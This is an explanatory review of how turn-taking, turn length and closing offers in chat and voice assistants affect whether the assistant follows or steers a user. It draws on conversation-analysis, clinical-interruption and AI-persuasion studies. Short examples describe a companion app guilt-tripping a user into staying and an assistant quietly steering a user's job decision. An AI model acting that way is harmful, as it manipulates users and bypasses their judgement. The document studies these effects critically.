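# How turn-taking structure shapes whether an AI assistant follows or leads a user

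## What it means to follow or lead in a conversation

Turn-taking is how the parties to a conversation settle who speaks next and for how long. Sociologists began to study it closely in the 1960s and 1970s, when audio recorders first became widely available. Computer scientists took it up in the 1980s as they tried to build programs that could converse. It now also matters for AI assistants, the chat programs that companies build on large language models. When someone asks an assistant about a recipe or broken code, it hardly matters who sets the direction as long as the answer works, but it matters a good deal when they ask about their marriage, a lump they have found, or a job they hate.

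An assistant follows when it takes up a direction the user has set, and leads when it sets a direction that the user takes up. Steering means moving a user's topic, choices or beliefs in a direction the user did not set, whether openly or not. Leading isn't always a fault. Someone who asks for advice wants some leading, and an assistant that kept to the topic while the user described taking two drugs that interact dangerously would be useless or even harmful. The concern is leading that the user neither asked for nor noticed. This might be more or less likely depending on how long the assistant's turns are, whether it asks or tells, whether it sums up what the user said, and how its turns end. Most of what we know about these features comes from conversations between people.

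### How conversation analysts work

Conversation analysts study recordings of naturally occurring talk, turn by turn, to find the practices people use to organise it. They place their recorders to disturb the talk as little as possible. *Systematically reviewing and synthesizing evidence from conversation analytic and related discursive research* (Parry and Land, 2013) describes how analysts then play the recordings repeatedly and collect every episode of one phenomenon, such as patients resisting a proposed treatment. They transcribe the episodes with pacing, intonation and overlap, and work out who does what, in which order and in which words.

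Conversation analysts support a claim about what a turn does by looking at the reply. Van Burgsteden (2023), in *Next-turn proof procedure*, gives the example of someone who says it's a beautiful day out, isn't it, and gets the reply "Yeh it's just gorgeous". The "Yeh" treats the remark as something to confirm, and "gorgeous" treats it as an opinion to match. Both the first speaker and the analyst can read the reply this way. Van Burgsteden concedes that "proof" is too strong a word, because a turn has a meaning even if nobody answers it, and because people can give evasive answers. In one rape trial, the defence lawyer put it to the witness that she knew the defendant was interested in her, "didn't you?" After more than a second of silence, she said that he had asked how she'd been, "just stuff like that". The lawyer had the right to ask and had designed the question to lead her, but she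 answered without following that lead.

Conversation analysis can't show causes. Its evidence is whatever the parties make observable to one another, as *How Speakers Orient to the Notable Absence of Talk* (2020), a study of silence in psychodynamic therapy, states outright. If a patient changes her mind but keeps it to herself, there is nothing to transcribe. Recordings also can't show what the same patient would have answered if the doctor had worded the question differently. Classic work in the field has not focused much on frequencies, as *Pain talk in hospice care* (2020) notes, though some researchers now use large databases and test interventions statistically. Robinson and Heritage (2014) discuss that approach for medicine in *Intervening with conversation analysis*. To learn whether a wording produces an answer, researchers have to assign wordings to doctors and compare the results.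 One good trial of that kind is stronger evidence about cause than a great many transcripts.

Clinics and therapy rooms are the best-studied places where one person is supposed to help another without taking over. In *Communication in Primary Healthcare* (2024), Barnes and Woods found 177 conversation-analytic studies of primary care alone, spread over four decades and 16 countries or health systems. *Innovative studies in organized helping* (Scarvaglieri, Muntigl and Graf, 2024) groups psychotherapy, counselling, coaching and helplines together as kinds of help given through talk. Helpers in all these settings face a similar difficulty, because they have to move things along and still leave the outcome up to the other person. A doctor knows more medicine than the patient, but only the patient can report the pain, and the patient has to live with the treatment. A therapist can't have the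 client's change of heart for them. Recordings show, second by second, how practitioners manage this difficulty or fail to.

*Doing-together with words* (2023) sets out the sociologist Anssi Peräkylä's general model of therapy talk. Someone takes a first turn, such as a client describing a quarrel. The therapist responds with the action under study, perhaps an interpretation, the client reacts, and a further turn closes the exchange. Each turn has to respond to the one before it. Pure leading and pure following are probably both rare, because even a very assertive interpretation builds on what the client just said, and a simple "go on" still directs the client to continue.

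### Turns, pairs and preference

A turn is one party's stretch of talk, which in a chat is one message. Speakers build turns out of units whose endings a listener can predict (Kendrick and Holler, 2024, *Conversation*). A transition-relevance place is a point where the turn could be complete and another party may start. For example, "I'm off to the shop" has one after "shop", even if the speaker then adds "if it's still open".

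An adjacency pair is two linked actions where the first makes the second expected. *Adjacency pair* (Eilittä and Vatanen, 2025) gives the example of a caller who asks a child, "Is your mummy there?" and the child answers, "Yes." It also shows what can happen when the second action doesn't come. A small boy says "Daddy", says it again, touches his father's neck and says it a third time before his father answers, "What". Remarks put less pressure on the listener to reply than questions do. When a man shovelling dung in a sheep stable remarked that it was like bottomless in there, nobody replied for more than half a minute.

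Asking a question gives a speaker power in a conversation, partly because it presses the other person to respond. The question also sets both the topic and what there is to say about it. Okada (2024) makes these points, drawing on earlier work, in *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model*, a thesis on how non-experts talk to a chat assistant.

Preference is the way a question or other first action favours one kind of response. If someone asks, "Come for a drink?", a yes comes quickly and simply ("Sure"), while a no tends to come later, with softening and a reason ("Oh, I'd love to, but I've got an early start"). The question favours a yes even if the person asking is exhausted and hoping for a no. Pillet-Shore (2023) reports in *Preference* that most scholars in the field hold that the term describes public conduct and has nothing to do with private desires,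 though a minority disagrees. On the majority view, the idea transfers to software quite easily, because we can ask which answer an assistant's question favours without deciding whether the assistant wants anything.

### How a chat assistant produces a turn

When a user submits a message, the chat program sends the language model the whole conversation so far, along with the developer's instructions, which the user usually can't see. The model then writes one message, a word or part of a word at a time, choosing each from those it has computed as likely to come next. In an ordinary chat, nothing more happens until the user writes again.

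The model behind an assistant has had further training, in which people's ratings of its answers push it towards replies they like. Okada calls this training a form of design, less visible than scripting a conversation by hand. If an assistant ends every message with an offer, the habit may come from this training or from a line in the developer's instructions, and the user can't easily tell which.

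The model receives the assistant's own earlier messages along with everything the user has said. It can draw on both when writing the next message, so an assistant can end up following its own lead, for example by building on a suggestion it made four turns ago.

### Talking, controlling, influencing, manipulating

Someone who complains that a chatbot took over may mean that it talked most, controlled the exchange, influenced what they believe, or manipulated them. A chatbot can do some of these without doing the others.

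Suppose a user asks for the whole of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, a poem she has known by heart since school. The assistant answers her dozen words with several thousand. She chose the topic and got what she asked for, and the reply didn't change what she believes.

A party has control of a conversation when their contribution sets what the exchange is about at that moment. A clinic receptionist who takes details over the phone ("Date of birth?", "Any allergies?") may say far less than a caller who rambles, but the receptionist still has control because they decide what every answer is about. They do this without changing the caller's beliefs.

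An assistant can influence a user's decision with a one-word answer. For example, a user spends four messages describing her plan to resign in March, then asks whether she keeps her bonus if she leaves before April. The assistant correctly answers "No," and she changes her mind about March. She did nearly all the talking and asked the only question, and the answer gave her a fact she could use in making her own decision.

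Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement instead of informing it, though philosophers disagree about exactly what counts. For example, a companion app's user asks, "Shall we stop there for tonight?" and the app replies, "If you want. I'll just be here on my own." The reply is short, and it answers a question she chose to ask. It doesn't change her beliefs, because she knows a program doesn't sit alone, but she feels guilty and stays another half hour.

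Real exchanges mix these ways of leading, and one can increase another, since whoever picks the questions gets more chances to influence the answers. But a remedy for one won't necessarily affect the others. For example, a cap on the length of assistant messages would cut the poem short but barely change what happens with the receptionist or the companion app.

### Rules for coding control

Control is the easiest of these to code from a transcript, and computational linguists worked out how to do it well before chat assistants existed. Whittaker and Stenton, in *Cues and control in Expert-Client Dialogues* (1988), analysed four telephone calls, 450 turns in all, in which customers rang an expert about software trouble. They sorted the utterances into four types and wrote a rule for each. Walker and Whittaker (1990), in *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, put the same rules in a table. With invented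 examples added, they are these:

| Type of utterance | Example | Who has control |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | "The disc is full." | The speaker, unless it answers a question |
| Command | "Restart the machine." | The speaker |
| Question | "Which version do you have?" | The speaker, unless it responds to a question or command |
| Prompt | "Uh-huh." | The hearer |

Answers are an exception because they respond to a question and so don't direct the exchange. The same is true of questions that only clarify the previous question ("Which disc?"). Some of the finer decisions matter a lot for assistants. Whittaker and Stenton counted softened advice, such as "What I would do if I were you", as a command. They counted a paraphrase of what someone had just said as a question, because it gets the listener to confirm or deny it. When a turn contained several utterances, they applied the rules only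 to the last.

Control stayed with one speaker for about eight turns at a time. In 36 of the 56 shifts, the speaker in control had signalled that he was finished, either with a bare "yeah" or by repeating or summing up what he had already said. In the other 20, his partner took control without any such signal. Whittaker and Stenton call these interruptions, and nine in ten of them stayed on the topic. The customer opened all the topics up to a certain point in the call, while laying out the problem, and then the expert led and opened the rest. Whittaker and Stenton suspected that this pattern was specific to diagnostic calls, but four calls were too few to confirm it.

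Walker and Whittaker expanded the data to 1,862 turns by adding a radio phone-in about money and sessions in which an instructor talked an apprentice through assembling a plastic water pump, some by telephone and some by keyboard. Every conversation included an expert, who controlled 51% of turns in the software calls, 60% on the radio show and 91% in the pump sessions, whether by telephone or keyboard. So expertise alone did not determine who had control. Walker and Whittaker's explanation is that callers knew the details of their own situation and the limits on what they could do about it, which the expert did not, while the apprentices were there to carry out instructions. Apprentices who needed to speak up mostly had to interrupt, and they made 73% of the interruptions in the pump sessions, compared with 29% for clients in the advice calls. The advice calls are surely the closer comparison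 for a user who is thinking about her job, and an assistant that controlled nine turns in ten would be treating her as someone there to carry out instructions.

These rules have remained in use. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Mixed Initiative in Information-Seeking Dialogues for Conversational Search* (2021) describes the 1990 paper as the first systematic study of mixed initiative, meaning dialogue in which the lead passes between the parties. The 2021 paper defines initiative as control over the direction of the dialogue. Other schemes make finer distinctions. In Sweden in the late 1980s, Per Linell and colleagues coded how far each turn responds to what came before and how strongly it calls for something next, and a single turn can do both.

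In *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* (1997), Chu-Carroll and Brown objected that a single thread of control hides the difference between dialogue initiative, held by whoever determines what the talk is about now, and task initiative, held by whoever directly proposes what to do. In their example, a student wants to take a course in natural language processing to meet a requirement and asks who teaches it. One adviser might point out that the student lacks a prerequisite. Another might point that out and then name a different course to take. Under the older rules, both advisers have taken the lead. Chu-Carroll and Brown say that both hold the dialogue initiative, but only the adviser who names another course holds the task initiative.

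In the planning dialogues that Chu-Carroll and Brown coded, one party held the task initiative while the other held the dialogue initiative in about a quarter of the turns. Agreement between coders was tolerable for dialogue initiative (a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and weaker for task initiative (0.57). Chu-Carroll and Brown attribute the lower figure to lopsided data, since one party held the task initiative almost throughout, and they may be right. The weaker agreement is still awkward, because task initiative seems closer to what people mean when they worry about steering.

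### A conversation about leaving a job

Here is an invented exchange, kept very short, with each turn coded by the control rules.

| Turn | Writer | Message | Type | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | "I've been thinking about leaving my job." | Assertion | User |
| 2 | Assistant | "What is it about the job?" | Question | Assistant |
| 3 | User | "My manager, mostly. The work is fine." | Assertion, answering | Assistant |
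| 4 | Assistant | "So it's your manager you want to leave, not the work." | Paraphrase, so a question | Assistant |
| 5 | User | "I suppose so." | Assertion, answering | Assistant |
| 6 | Assistant | "Okay." | Prompt | User |
| 7 | User | "What do people usually do about that?" | Question | User |
| 8 | Assistant | "Most of them try changing teams before they give notice." | Assertion, answering | User |
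| 9 | User | "I hadn't thought of changing teams." | Assertion | User |
| 10 | Assistant | "Would you like me to draft a note asking about openings?" | Question | Assistant |

The assistant wrote 39 of the 69 words and had control in five of the ten turns. The conversation is balanced by those measures, much like the software calls, but a reader who goes through it line by line will probably judge differently who is leading.

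From turn 2 to turn 5 the rules place control with the assistant, yet the assistant seems to be following. It asks about the thing the user brought up, and then it says her answer back to her. She supplies the substance. Linell's kind of coding copes better with turn 3, which answers the question and then volunteers something nobody had asked about, that the work is fine. (Turn 4 is a little less innocent than it looks. She had said "mostly", and the word has gone.)

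The user has control from turn 6 to turn 9, and this is where the conversation changes course. In turn 6 the assistant gives her control in the plainest way the rules allow, by replying only "Okay", which chat assistants rarely do. She uses it to ask a question. In turn 8 the assistant brings up changing teams, which she had never mentioned, but control stays with her because turn 8 is an assertion that answers her question. She also has control in turn 9, where she takes up the idea. If turn 8 were reworded as "Try changing teams before you give notice", it would be a command and control would pass to the assistant, even though the idea would be the same and her reply might well be too. A coder could argue that turn 8 is already advice in disguise and should count as a command as it stands. But a command is defined by what the speaker intends, and intentions are harder to attribute to a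 language model than to a person at a help desk.

At turn 10, applying the rules gives the same result as a reader's judgment. The assistant asks a question and proposes something to do, so it holds both the task initiative and the dialogue initiative. It also treats changing teams as more or less settled, although the user had said only that the idea hadn't occurred to her. A closing offer is a question, suggestion or offer at the end of an assistant's turn that proposes what happens next.

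A conversation analyst would start from turn 9, where the user says, "I hadn't thought of changing teams." This shows that she took turn 8 as a new idea, which is decent evidence that this direction came from the assistant. One can measure steering similarly, by counting how often users take up a suggestion. But turn 9 can't show whether she would have thought of this herself in a day or two, or whether she now believes that most people in her position try another team first, a claim for which turn 8 offers no support.

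Real assistant messages run far longer than ten words, and coding only the last utterance of a long message gives odd results. If turn 8 were four paragraphs on how to change teams, with steps, a timetable and a warning about references, the code would still depend only on how the message ended. Ending with "It's your decision, of course", an assertion in answer to her question, would leave control with the user, but adding "Shall I start on the note?" would give the assistant control of the entire message. Chu-Carroll and Brown counted a party as holding the task initiative if any utterance in the turn directly proposed what to do, which suits long messages better. Anyone who codes chat logs with the older rules would do well to split each message into separate utterances first.

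## Who gets to speak: turn allocation in clinics and in chat

A four-paragraph answer is normal in a chat window but rare in face-to-face conversation, where someone else would usually speak after a sentence or two. Turn allocation, which determines who speaks next, also strongly influences how long each person speaks. In *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974) derived a set of turn-allocation rules from recordings of everyday talk. Researchers still use these rules to describe how turn-taking in clinics and with voice assistants differs from everyday talk.

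### The rules of ordinary conversation

The units that make up a turn can be as short as a word or as long as a whole sentence. Each time a unit reaches a transition-relevance place, the parties have three options, in a fixed order:

1. If the speaker has already picked someone to go next, for example by asking them a question, that person has both the right and the duty to speak.
2. If the speaker hasn't picked anyone, anyone else may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
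3. If nobody else starts, the speaker may go on.

If the speaker continues, the same options apply again at the end of each new unit until someone else takes over.

Suppose Ruth tells two friends at lunch, "I've finally sold the car." Either friend can come in after "car". If neither does, Ruth can add, "It took three months," and they get another chance after "months". If she then asks, "Did you ever sell yours, Tom?" the next turn is Tom's. Ruth has to pick him before her sentence ends, since after that either friend might start. Her friends have to be quick too, because she may carry on. People trying to start early sometimes start together, and Sacks and colleagues found that overlaps are common but brief.

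Under these rules a speaker starts with a right to one unit only. Turns have no maximum length, and people do tell ten-minute stories, but they get each further sentence because the others pass up a chance to speak. Sacks and colleagues therefore describe a turn as "interactively determined". The speaker makes the possible endings recognisable, and the listeners affect where the turn stops by speaking at one or staying silent. Listeners can also speak at an ending to fix a misunderstanding early. If Tom thinks Ruth has sold the other car, he can ask, "The Volvo?" before she tells a story that depends on which car it was.

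Other kinds of talk settle more of this beforehand. A formal debate fixes the whole order of speakers. In a meeting, the chair speaks first and again after each of the others, and can use each of those turns to choose who goes next. Sacks and colleagues observed that turns get longer as more of the order is fixed in advance. They gave no counts, but this follows fairly naturally from the rules, since listeners who can't come in have no way to keep a turn short.

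### Question, answer and the doctor's next move

A medical consultation is closer to a meeting than to lunch with friends. In *The Discourse of Medicine*, a 1984 book based on recorded consultations, Elliot Mishler described a basic unit of three moves. The doctor asks a question, the patient answers, and the doctor then responds to the answer, usually going straight on to another question. Here is an invented example:

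| Speaker | Words | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | "Where does it hurt?" | Question |
| Patient | "Here, mostly at night, when I'm lying there worrying about work." | Answer |
| Doctor | "Okay. Is it sharp or dull?" | Response, then a new question |

Speaking right after the patient's answer gives the doctor power. By saying "okay", the doctor treats the answer as complete, then asks about the pain and not the worry about work. The 1974 rules allow the patient to go on after "work", but the doctor usually starts first, and the new question then obliges the patient to answer again. Patients could avoid this by asking questions themselves, but Richard Frankel found that they rarely do in these visits.

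Schoolteachers use much the same sequence. Waring (2026) notes in *Developing Interactional Competence in the Era of ChatGPT* that language learners in a classroom usually get the middle slot, between the teacher's question and feedback. This arrangement is a particular concern in medicine because the patient and the doctor may understand the illness differently. In *Time to Listen More and Talk Less*, an editorial on doctors' interruptions, Bokhour and Cutrona recall Mishler's argument that patients describe living with an illness while doctors work with a biomedical account of it. Mishler showed doctors interrupting the patient's account in favour of their own.

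### How soon doctors come in

A patient has the best chance of setting a visit's direction at the start. Beckman and Frankel reported in 1984 that doctors at one primary care practice interrupted patients in 69% of visits, after 18 seconds on average. Similar studies found averages of 23 seconds in 1999 and 16.5 seconds in 2004.

Singh Ospina, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting the Patient's Agenda*, analyzed recordings of 112 visits from earlier trials of shared decision-making tools in Minnesota and Wisconsin. Clinicians asked for the patient's concerns, with a question such as "What can I do for you today?", in 40 visits (36%). They interrupted the patient in 27 of those 40, after a median of 11 seconds. The other 13 patients finished in a median of 6 seconds.

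The 11 seconds became the best-known result, and Singh Ospina and colleagues concluded that doctors now interrupt sooner than earlier studies had found. That comparison is shaky, because the earlier figures are means and this one is a median. One patient in the 2019 sample spoke for 234 seconds before the interruption, which alone would contribute almost nine seconds to a mean of 27 cases. The finding that 72 of the 112 patients were never asked an opening question seems to matter more for who sets the direction. Even so, many of these visits had a topic before they began. Clinicians asked an opening question in 49% of primary care visits but only 20% of specialist visits, where a referral had often settled the reason for coming.

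Mohammed and Yeung (2019), in a letter titled *Physicians Interrupting Patients*, called the interpretation self-contradictory. They argued that if patients need 6 seconds and doctors wait 11, at least half of the patients should already have stated their concern. But a patient who finishes in 6 seconds can't be interrupted at 11, so the short statements end up in the uninterrupted group. Singh Ospina and colleagues also thought that many of the completed statements came from patients saying they had no concerns. They cite earlier work in which patients who had the chance to describe their concerns talked for 92 seconds on average. In a reply with the same title, Phillips, Singh Ospina and Montori (2019) granted that clinicians often can't realistically complete a visit in the time allotted, whether or not they interrupt.

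### What counts as an interruption

A larger disagreement is whether these interruptions are bad. *Physicians' and Patients' Interruptions in Clinical Practice* (Plug, van Dulmen and colleagues, 2022) counted 2,405 interruptions in 84 consultations with 17 Dutch family doctors, about 29 per visit. It classed 83% as cooperative, meaning they kept the content and flow of the talk going, for example by asking for clarification. Only 13% were intrusive, such as a change of topic. Patients interrupted more than doctors did (55.5% of the total) and also made more of the intrusive interruptions. In the 56% of visits where the doctor interrupted first, that interruption came after 36 seconds on average and was cooperative nine times in ten.

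The American and Dutch figures conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers defined interruptions differently. Plug and colleagues counted an interruption only when someone started talking while the other person's turn was audibly incomplete. Singh Ospina and colleagues counted one when the clinician stopped the patient from finishing the statement of concerns. For example, a patient says, "I've been getting headaches," and is about to mention a second problem. The doctor waits for the end of the sentence and asks, "How long have you had them?" Because the doctor comes in at a transition-relevance place, this is an interruption only under the American definition. Closed questions like this made up 59% of the interruptions in the American study.

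The American measure is more useful for judging who leads. The doctor's question about how long the headaches have lasted is polite, well timed and on topic, but it still determines what the patient talks about next. Most interruptions in Whittaker and Stenton's software calls also took control without leaving the topic. Cooperative interruptions may well make for better medicine, as Plug and colleagues suggest, but their study didn't measure patients' reactions or outcomes. The evidence on the other side is also thin. In the 2004 study, doctors who failed to ask for the patient's concerns understood the main reasons for the visit 24% less well, but that is only an association.

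### Strict alternation in chat

In an ordinary chat program, the user and the assistant strictly alternate, so neither can interrupt the other. *Beyond Turn-taking* (Kim, Chang and Bak, 2025) compares this to chess.

This arrangement gives the user more room for her opening statement than most patients get. She can spend ten minutes describing her headaches, delete half of it and start again, and the assistant can't interrupt with a question after 11 seconds. It also can't start the conversation unasked, though the developer's instructions are already in place when she arrives.

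The user gives up that room when she presses Enter. In terms of the 1974 rules, sending any message selects the assistant as next speaker, whether or not she meant to. If she sends "I've been thinking about leaving my job" and intends to say more, she will get a full reply to that one line. A friend on a messaging app might wait while she sent three lines in a row. The American researchers treated a patient's statement as complete when the patient signalled that it was, for instance with "that's all", but a chat program treats every sent message as complete. The assistant can then ask about one part of an account the user hadn't finished, as the doctor did with the headaches.

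Each sentence the assistant writes ends at a transition-relevance place, but the user can't take the turn there. She can only wait or press a stop button, and stopping the output doesn't convey what was wrong, so she still has to write a new message to explain. Suppose she asks how to tell her manager she is leaving, meaning leaving early on Friday, and the first line of the reply is about resignation letters. Face to face, she would correct this within seconds, but in chat the assistant may write five more paragraphs on notice periods and references before she does.

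So the format gives the user the first move, but she can't limit the length of the assistant's turn while it is under way. Developers can limit it through training or instructions, and she can ask for short answers beforehand, but she doesn't get the repeated chances to end a long turn that listeners usually have. Ruth's friends show some willingness to listen when they let her talk for ten minutes, but a user's silence while an assistant writes 600 words doesn't show that she is willing to read them.

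This argument faces two fair objections. First, the user can also write as much as she likes, since the assistant can't cut her off either, though a model can write several hundred words in seconds and most people can't. Second, a reader can skim or skip, unlike a listener, so a long message may take up less of her attention than its length suggests. The argument shows only that nothing in the exchange itself keeps the assistant's turn short. Experiments are needed to find out how much long turns affect what people believe.

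### A chatbot that users can interrupt

Text chat can allocate turns differently. Kim and colleagues first asked seven pairs of people to plan a group retreat in a chat window where each could see the other typing. The participants soon behaved much as people do in speech. They answered questions before the other person had finished typing them, typed "yeah" while the other was mid-sentence, and deleted their own words when both typed at once.

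The researchers then built OverlapBot, a chatbot that can respond while the user is still typing and drops its current reply if the user types over it. Eighteen people talked to it for ten minutes and to a conventional chatbot for another ten. On average, users sent 13 messages to OverlapBot and 7.6 to the conventional chatbot. With OverlapBot, users' messages were about 31% shorter and the chatbot's were 25% shorter. People also found they could quickly take the turn back by typing "stop" or "okay" over the reply and then asking for something else.

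Shorter turns did not give users a larger part of the conversation. OverlapBot sent more than twice as many messages as the conventional chatbot, and each was still about three times as long as a typical user message. Multiplying average message length by average number of messages, the chatbot's share of the text was roughly 73% with the conventional chatbot and 80% with OverlapBot.

Some users also disliked that OverlapBot could interrupt them, as doctors interrupt patients, when strict alternation had protected them from this. One compared it to "an annoying friend who interrupts", and another felt pressed to finish quickly.

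The study can't show that overlap itself caused the shorter messages. Kim and colleagues trained OverlapBot partly on telephone conversations, which are full of short utterances, while the conventional chatbot ran the same base model without that training. The conventional chatbot also hid its reply until it was complete, whereas most commercial chat programs show the text as the model produces it.

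### Breaking in by voice

Voice assistants let users interrupt mid-turn again, and ChatGPT's voice mode allowed this by 2025. In *Everything Counts*, Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025) studied recordings of people in France using it at home. In one recording, a beginner called Cédric is learning a card game from the assistant. He asks how many cards each player gets, but the assistant keeps explaining combinations. He interrupts, saying "wait, wait, take it easy" in French, and asks again. This time the assistant stops and answers. In a text chat, he would have had to stop the message and type.

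But the voice mode also stops when nobody wants it to. OpenAI hasn't published how the mode is triggered to speak, but Rudaz and colleagues infer from the company's developer documentation that it detects speech and then waits for a silence. That method would count a murmured "uh-huh" as a turn, even though people use such murmurs to pass up the chance to speak.

Emma, a first-time user with macular degeneration, wanted the assistant to read her a newspaper article. It said it would, she said "okay", and it broke off after a word and a half. This happened five times in a short stretch, including after "yes", "alright", "absolutely" and "there you go". Each time she was encouraging it to continue. The only "yes" that didn't stop it was one she whispered. She also had to tell it twice that she wanted the article itself, because it kept giving her summaries.

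People who knew the system had learned to work around it. To tell Cédric that each player gets three cards, one of his friends held up three fingers and mouthed the word so that the phone wouldn't pick it up. The assistant, meanwhile, recommended ten. The friends kept their own view of the game, but they had to discuss it silently. These are a few closely analysed cases from a corpus of 11 recordings, so they show how the problem works but not how often it occurs.

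Pauses cause the opposite problem. Waring compared 30 recordings of English learners talking with ChatGPT and 30 of learners talking with proficient speakers, all starting from the same prompt, in which two classmates meet on a Monday. In one ChatGPT recording, a learner said "I like that's" and stopped for three seconds, apparently searching for words. The assistant replied, "that sounds great." If it was relying on silence to detect the end of his turn, he lost the turn by hesitating. When a learner in the other set searched for words in a similar way, the human partner supplied the missing phrase and the learner went on. People who speak slowly, or who are working out what they think about a hard subject, are likely to have this problem with a system that relies on silence.

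In other respects the learners had a lot of freedom with ChatGPT. They told long stories, changed the subject and asked it questions, which they seldom get to do in class. Waring found the same freedom in one-to-one talk with proficient speakers, so it may come from having a single partner. But the proficient speakers mixed one-word replies with longer ones and said "mm hm" while the learner was talking. ChatGPT's turns typically ran to several units, mostly full clauses, and came after noticeable gaps.

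ChatGPT also tended to move on without checking that it had understood. When asked which opera she had seen, one learner said *Moby Dick*, and three seconds later ChatGPT replied that *La Bohème* was a classic. A human partner would probably have asked her to repeat the name. Instead, the conversation moved to an opera she hadn't mentioned, and it was left to her to correct the mistake. An assistant can lead someone off topic this way without proposing anything. Waring doesn't report how often this happened, and these were practice conversations on a set theme, so we can't infer from them how common it is in ordinary use.

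Newer "full-duplex" models can listen while they speak, which should make it easier for them to keep talking through a user's "uh-huh", but they still need a way to decide when to speak. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *DUPLEXGEN*, a separate project from the OverlapBot study, that current models apply the same norm in every setting. They recruited 248 people to read utterances a piece at a time and judge whether an assistant should keep listening, give a brief acknowledgement or take the turn. Raters chose acknowledgements more often in tutoring, joint planning and interviews, and chose taking the turn more often in negotiation, persuasion and social chat. However, they were reading someone else's words and might be less patient with an assistant that interrupted their own.

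## How the length of a turn affects its influence

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of long turns on people's beliefs by shortening them. They mainly wanted to know whether AI models or skilled human persuaders were better at changing minds, and they limited the length of the AI's messages to find out why the AI kept winning.

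### An experiment with capped messages

Each participant rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text with a partner who was trying to persuade them. The partner was either a person or an AI model, and the researchers didn't tell the participant which. The two took strict turns, as in a conversation with an ordinary chatbot, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The participant then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

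The strongest human persuaders were 43 competitive debaters who had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had helped choose the issues and had been paid to research them. After losing to the AI, they spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI was still 4.1 percentage points more persuasive afterwards.

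The researchers also ran the AI under limits on length and speed based on the debaters' own messages. Before coaching, debaters averaged about 54 words and a minute and a half per message, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Under the limits, the AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per message, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take about 1.7 points. The AI was 4.2 points more persuasive without the limits than with them.

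The uncapped AI shifted agreement by about 13.9 points compared with the control group. The cap removed four-fifths of the words in each message and reduced the shift by 4.2 points, leaving 9.7 points, or about 70% of the effect. Given the margin of error on the 4.2, the true share could be anywhere from about 60% to 80%.

The capped AI still persuaded people about as well as expert humans did. On the same task, members of the public managed 4.7 points and professional canvassers from a fundraising firm managed 6.9. An assistant as persuasive as a champion debater would have a lot of influence over its users, even in 55-word messages.

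Participants also rated their partners. The capped AI scored 11.8 points lower than the uncapped AI on the strength of its arguments, and about the same amount lower on how much people felt they had learned. It scored only 6 or 7 points lower on how well people felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation. Participants rated the capped AI 7.5 points more human.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants for their views again, and 2,782 replied. Among these people, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If the 4.2 points that the AI gained from long, fast messages faded at the same rate as its overall effect, about 0.6 would remain. That is small for one conversation, but people may talk to an assistant every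 day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

### What else the cap changed

The cap changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A 92-second wait gives people time to think of objections, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave them less opportunity to do so. But opinions formed with little scrutiny tend to fade sooner, and the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders'. Waiting might also have led some participants to end the conversation early, which they could do after the second turn, and so to see fewer arguments.

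To separate the effect of length from that of speed, researchers would need to test short messages that arrive at once and long ones that arrive slowly. The test of short, fast messages matters more in practice, because a developer might well shorten an assistant's messages but would be unlikely to make users wait a minute and a half for 55 words.

The AI's instructions also matter. The researchers told every model to persuade with facts and evidence, which is particularly difficult under a word limit. A limit might weaken an appeal to guilt much less, such as the companion app's ten-word reply about being left on its own. Human persuaders in the experiment reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations. The AI's lead over them in those conversations was 6.0 points, about the same as its overall lead over human persuaders,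 so they apparently did about as well without relying mainly on facts.

A further experiment measured behaviour but did not include a capped AI. Participants talked to an AI or a professional canvasser and could then give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on every technique the researchers asked about. The gaps were largest for helping people plan how to act and for building from small commitments to larger ones, followed by giving facts about what a donation achieves. A request for a small commitment fits into 55 words, so a cap might reduce donations less than it reduced changes of opinion.

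The models also obeyed the word limit only loosely. When the researchers asked for messages near the target length, some models regularly ran over and others fell short. Each day, the researchers therefore gave each model a new target, designed to bring its average back to the debaters' by the end:

new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of conversations already collected. Suppose E is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations. Its new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. This method controls the average but lets individual messages vary, so it isn't a strict cap on the length of every turn. It also suggests that a developer who tells a model to keep its answers to 50 words may not get 50-word answers.

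### Words and claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the long messages worked because they contained more facts. They used software to count checkable claims, such as "rents rose by 9% last year." The uncapped AI made about three times as many as the capped one.

| Persuader | Words per message | Checkable claims per conversation | Persuasion, in points over control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 | 4 to 5 | 9.7 |
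| Capped AI | 55 | About 12 | About 9.7 |
| Uncapped AI | 294 | About 37 | About 13.9 |

Across 13 groups of conversations, with human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims closely predicted persuasion (an R² of 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit). The researchers fitted persuasion to the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling goes with roughly the same gain, and later claims add less than earlier ones. This helps explain why the AI kept about 70% of its effect with two-thirds fewer claims. Judging by the two AI rows alone, persuasion falls by about 2.6 points each time the number of claims is halved.

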